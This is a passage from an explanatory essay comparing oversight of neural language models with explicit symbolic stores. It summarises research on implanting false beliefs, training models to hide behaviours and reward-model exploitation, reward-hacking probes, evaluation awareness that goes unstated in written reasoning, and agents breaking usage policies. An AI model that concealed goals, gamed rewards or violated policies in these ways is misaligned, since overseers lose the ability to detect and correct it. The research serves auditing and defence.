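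Another approach is to read neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Researchers had largely given up on this because many neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. One well-known neuron, from a network that processes images, was active for cars seen from the front as well as for the faces of cats. A 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the outlook is much better. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

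Cammarata argues that many neurons appear to do a mixture of jobs because their original job expanded. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata offers all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a separate job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a given passage. The second model's predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. The description "refrigerated medicines" would be enough to tell a passage about insulin from a football report, but an overseer may need to know whether the neuron also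 responds to medicines that don't need refrigeration.

The same researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This left 320 neurons in each layer, so in a model with 40 such layers, an overseer would still have 12,800 to read for every word or part of a word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports similar measurements of 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increases, but the largest model needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. As with a growing AtomSpace, an overseer may be able to read each item, but reading the whole gets harder as the system grows.

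Neurons do have a practical advantage over the main alternative, which is to train a second network to break activations down into "features". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's workings about as compactly as these features do, so an overseer can read neurons without having to train and trust a second network.

Individual facts still have no single location. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. It also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking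 tool. A technician who traced the belief about insulin might find readable neurons for medicines, cold and spoilage, but could not remove the belief by removing one of them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into English. They train two copies of a model together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and after training the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

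The descriptions of activations can get details wrong, such as naming a king whom a text about a dynasty never mentions, but they usually get the theme right. The researchers therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring words and then check them in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in other languages. They had to inspect this data to confirm the cause.

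### Correcting a belief

In a neural network, the closest equivalent to editing a stored statement is changing the weights that carry a fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested leading editing methods on realistic questions and found an average success rate of 38.5%, far below the rates reported earlier. Success dropped much further when the researchers made edits one after another, as a pharmacy would have to whenever a supplier or formula changed.

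An edit can also change too few related facts or too many. If an athlete changes teams, a model should update facts that depend on the team but not the athlete's nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that even a modest edit can corrupt facts that should stay the same if they lie close to the edited fact or are densely clustered.

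Further training on suitable documents works better. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights, and training the model on 40,000 documents, written by a language model, that treated the belief as true. One of the 24 beliefs was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The researchers then looked for signs that the belief had taken hold:

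- They gave the model tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.
- They had a second model argue against the belief over four turns.

Weight editing did badly throughout. With prompting, the model used the beliefs in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. After training on documents, it used most of the beliefs in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. Training on documents was less reliable for blatantly false beliefs. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

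Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods, whereas a hospital would want to replace an outdated belief with a true one. Both tasks override what the model learned earlier, and "the new eye drops need refrigeration" resembles the plausible claims that were implanted most successfully. So the method would probably work for the pharmacy, though it would require thousands of documents and a round of training. Its effect would also be harder to predict than in NARS, where the pharmacist's denial may barely change a well-supported belief, but anyone can calculate the result beforehand. The hospital would have to train a language model and then test it to find out the result.

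In the same experiments, an ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. This correctly reflected what the model believed, but it would not have helped an overseer find false beliefs. The researchers then used a smaller model to train probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training.

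Training on false documents may affect unrelated beliefs too. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a probe of the 8B model before training gave true statements an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training the model on any one of three false beliefs reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Two sets of neutral or truthful data left the gap about the same, which is encouraging for a hospital that would train on true documents. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood can't be the whole explanation.

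The same experiments measured whether implanting a belief also changed related beliefs. When the 8B model learned that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, the probability of that belief rose by 0.54 and that of its consequences by 0.16. When it learned wrong instructions for baking cakes, the probability of the belief rose by 0.38, but that of its consequences fell by 0.02. This resembles the outdated conclusion about eye drops that can persist in NARS after someone corrects the premise. In a smaller model, the consequences changed more consistently with the implanted belief, but unrelated beliefs also shifted. Each group had only 20 statements, so the exact figures are uncertain.

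Deleting knowledge from a neural network is harder still. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. By contrast, a technician who deletes a statement from an explicit store can confirm that it is gone, though the system may later derive it again.

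### Stating values

Developers state values for language models in ordinary prose. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that Claude's constitution says Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. A hospital could write its rules about insulin in the same way, with reasons and exceptions, without knowing Narsese.

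But such a document has to shape the model through training; it isn't a goal store from which the model's actions follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) points out that Anthropic combines several training methods, including the modelling of specific character traits, so the influence of any one is unclear to outsiders. It adds that the constitution leaves Claude to balance competing principles, so it doesn't fully specify the intended behaviour when values conflict. NARS has the same gap, because the hospital can enter several goals without deciding how much each matters.

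There is good evidence that written descriptions can shape behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown a particular behaviour, such as flattery. When they told the model it was PRISM-4, it behaved that way. These were single, fairly narrow behaviours, whereas following a constitution requires judgement across many situations.

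*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures how well models follow a whole specification, using 596 prompts written to cover every text-related policy section of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, the developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three, so only a reply with a single haiku complies with the spec. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is at least 6.

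GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement reflects changes to the Model Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts are simple and everyday, with no tricks, and that the scores weight every prompt equally. A model that fails 13% of the prompts might be failing on tone or on safety.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their makers' published rules, mainly using each company's own models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on its constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. The audit tests whether a company's rules, model and judge are consistent. If the judge misreads a rule in the same way as the model, the score will not reflect the error.

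Results vary far more when models act as agents. According to *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, all 16 models in one set of tests took actions that their own maker's usage policy prohibits. Opus 4.8 did so in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%. Nine models did so in most runs. Every scenario involved something the policies forbid, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. They are still the more relevant figures for a pharmacy, whose model would place and cancel orders as well as answer questions. Chan wants developers themselves to report how closely their models follow their specifications.

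### Finding a goal that nobody announced

A technician can list the active goals in a NARS, but a language model has no such list, so an auditor has to infer its goals from its behaviour, activations or training data. Researchers study how well this works by training a goal into a model and asking auditors to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) made a well-known model for this purpose, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe and reuse. It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and another was scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers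 then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

In earlier work with this model, auditing agents succeeded only with access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 their tool for translating activations into English, and it could then find the root cause without seeing the training data. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations behind the reply, and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

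The tool helped the agent connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number it found. This help depended on which layer of the network the tool was trained on, and reward models never appeared in the output of a version trained on a later layer. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly looked in the wrong part of it. So an auditor with more to read may do worse, which would also be a concern for anyone auditing a large explicit store.

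Tests on one model can't show how auditors would fare in general, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

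| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper that collected many varied samples of the model's text | 58.0% |

Tools that examined the models' internals did less well than the best tools that only sampled their text. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models trained on documents, but hardly helped with models trained on example conversations. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored or could not interpret. Similarly, people in the New York apartment experiments could see a model's workings and still miss its mistakes.

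Some behaviours were also much harder to find than others. Using conversation alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. Every model had a behaviour to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model. The investigating agent was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

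Neurons may also help here. In *Part 2* of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This requires a copy of the earlier model, which a company auditing its own model would normally have but a hospital that rents a model might not.

Overseers can continuously monitor for a kind of misconduct they already know to look for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task). Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. A similar probe to detect when a system is cancelling another department's order to solve its own shortage would first need examples of that conduct.

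Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent of AuditBench on an explicit store, which would mean planting an unwanted goal in a NARS or an AtomSpace and timing how long auditors take to find it. Auditors should easily find a goal stored as a single readable statement, but might not easily find one that depends on several compound terms or is only implicit in Hyperon.

### Following the reasoning

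Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it much as they would read a chain of PLN inferences. But the written reasoning is more text from the model and can leave out something that affected the answer, whereas a PLN chain is the calculation that produced the conclusion.

In one small example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the couplet's ending about half the time, so the model's output depended partly on a plan it had not written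 down.

Whether a model represents that it is being tested matters more for oversight, because a model that does might behave differently in real use. The researchers compared how often Opus 4.6 wrote that it was being tested with how often descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The descriptions mentioned it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. Written mentions exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, a scenario about blackmail. As a check, the researchers also looked at 50 transcripts from real programming work. The descriptions flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations.

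These measurements moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or altered the relevant activations directly, which suggests the tool detects something real. The rates are rough, however. On the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less awareness than the written text did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word parts from each long reply. The figures also cover only one kind of omission, so they don't show how often written reasoning is faithful in general.

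Similarly, Slocum and colleagues noticed that once their reasoning model had reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely revised it, even when told to look for contradictions. In such cases, a reader may learn more from the first few lines of the reasoning than from the long argument that follows.

The problem seems to be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted towards methods that monitor activations directly. If the pharmacy's model could decide to cancel an order without writing down why, the hospital would need such methods too, or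 a guard that blocks the cancellation whatever the reason.

### The tasks side by side

The table's figures for neural networks come from experiments on language models of different sizes, and they include many failures. Most entries for explicit stores follow from how the systems work. Nobody has measured how often people succeed at the same tasks in an explicit store of comparable size, so the lack of recorded failures doesn't show that the tasks are easy there.

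| Task | In an explicit store | Basis | In a neural network | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a belief | Query the statement and see its truth-value and, within limits, its sources | Design argument, plus a demonstration with one small game | Probes averaged up to 93.5% accuracy on simple statements, and most neurons seem to have a short description | Experiment |
| Correct a belief | Calculate the effect of a denial beforehand, though old conclusions may persist | Design argument, from the published rules | Direct edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, and training on documents usually worked for plausible claims | Experiment |
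| State a value | Enter a goal or anti-goal, whose terms may later change their meaning | Experiment for four cases with one button, design argument for the rest | Models passed 72% to 89% of everyday tests, and agents broke their makers' policies in 2% to 79% of runs | Experiment |
| Find an unwanted goal | List the active goals, which leaves out implicit ones | Design argument | An auditing agent found planted behaviours in 35.5% of runs by conversation and 58.0% with the best tool | Experiment |
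| Follow the reasoning | Read a log of the inferences, which need not show whether the premises are right | Design argument, plus experience with MYCIN | On seven of 16 evaluations, activations showed awareness of testing that the model never put in writing | Experiment |
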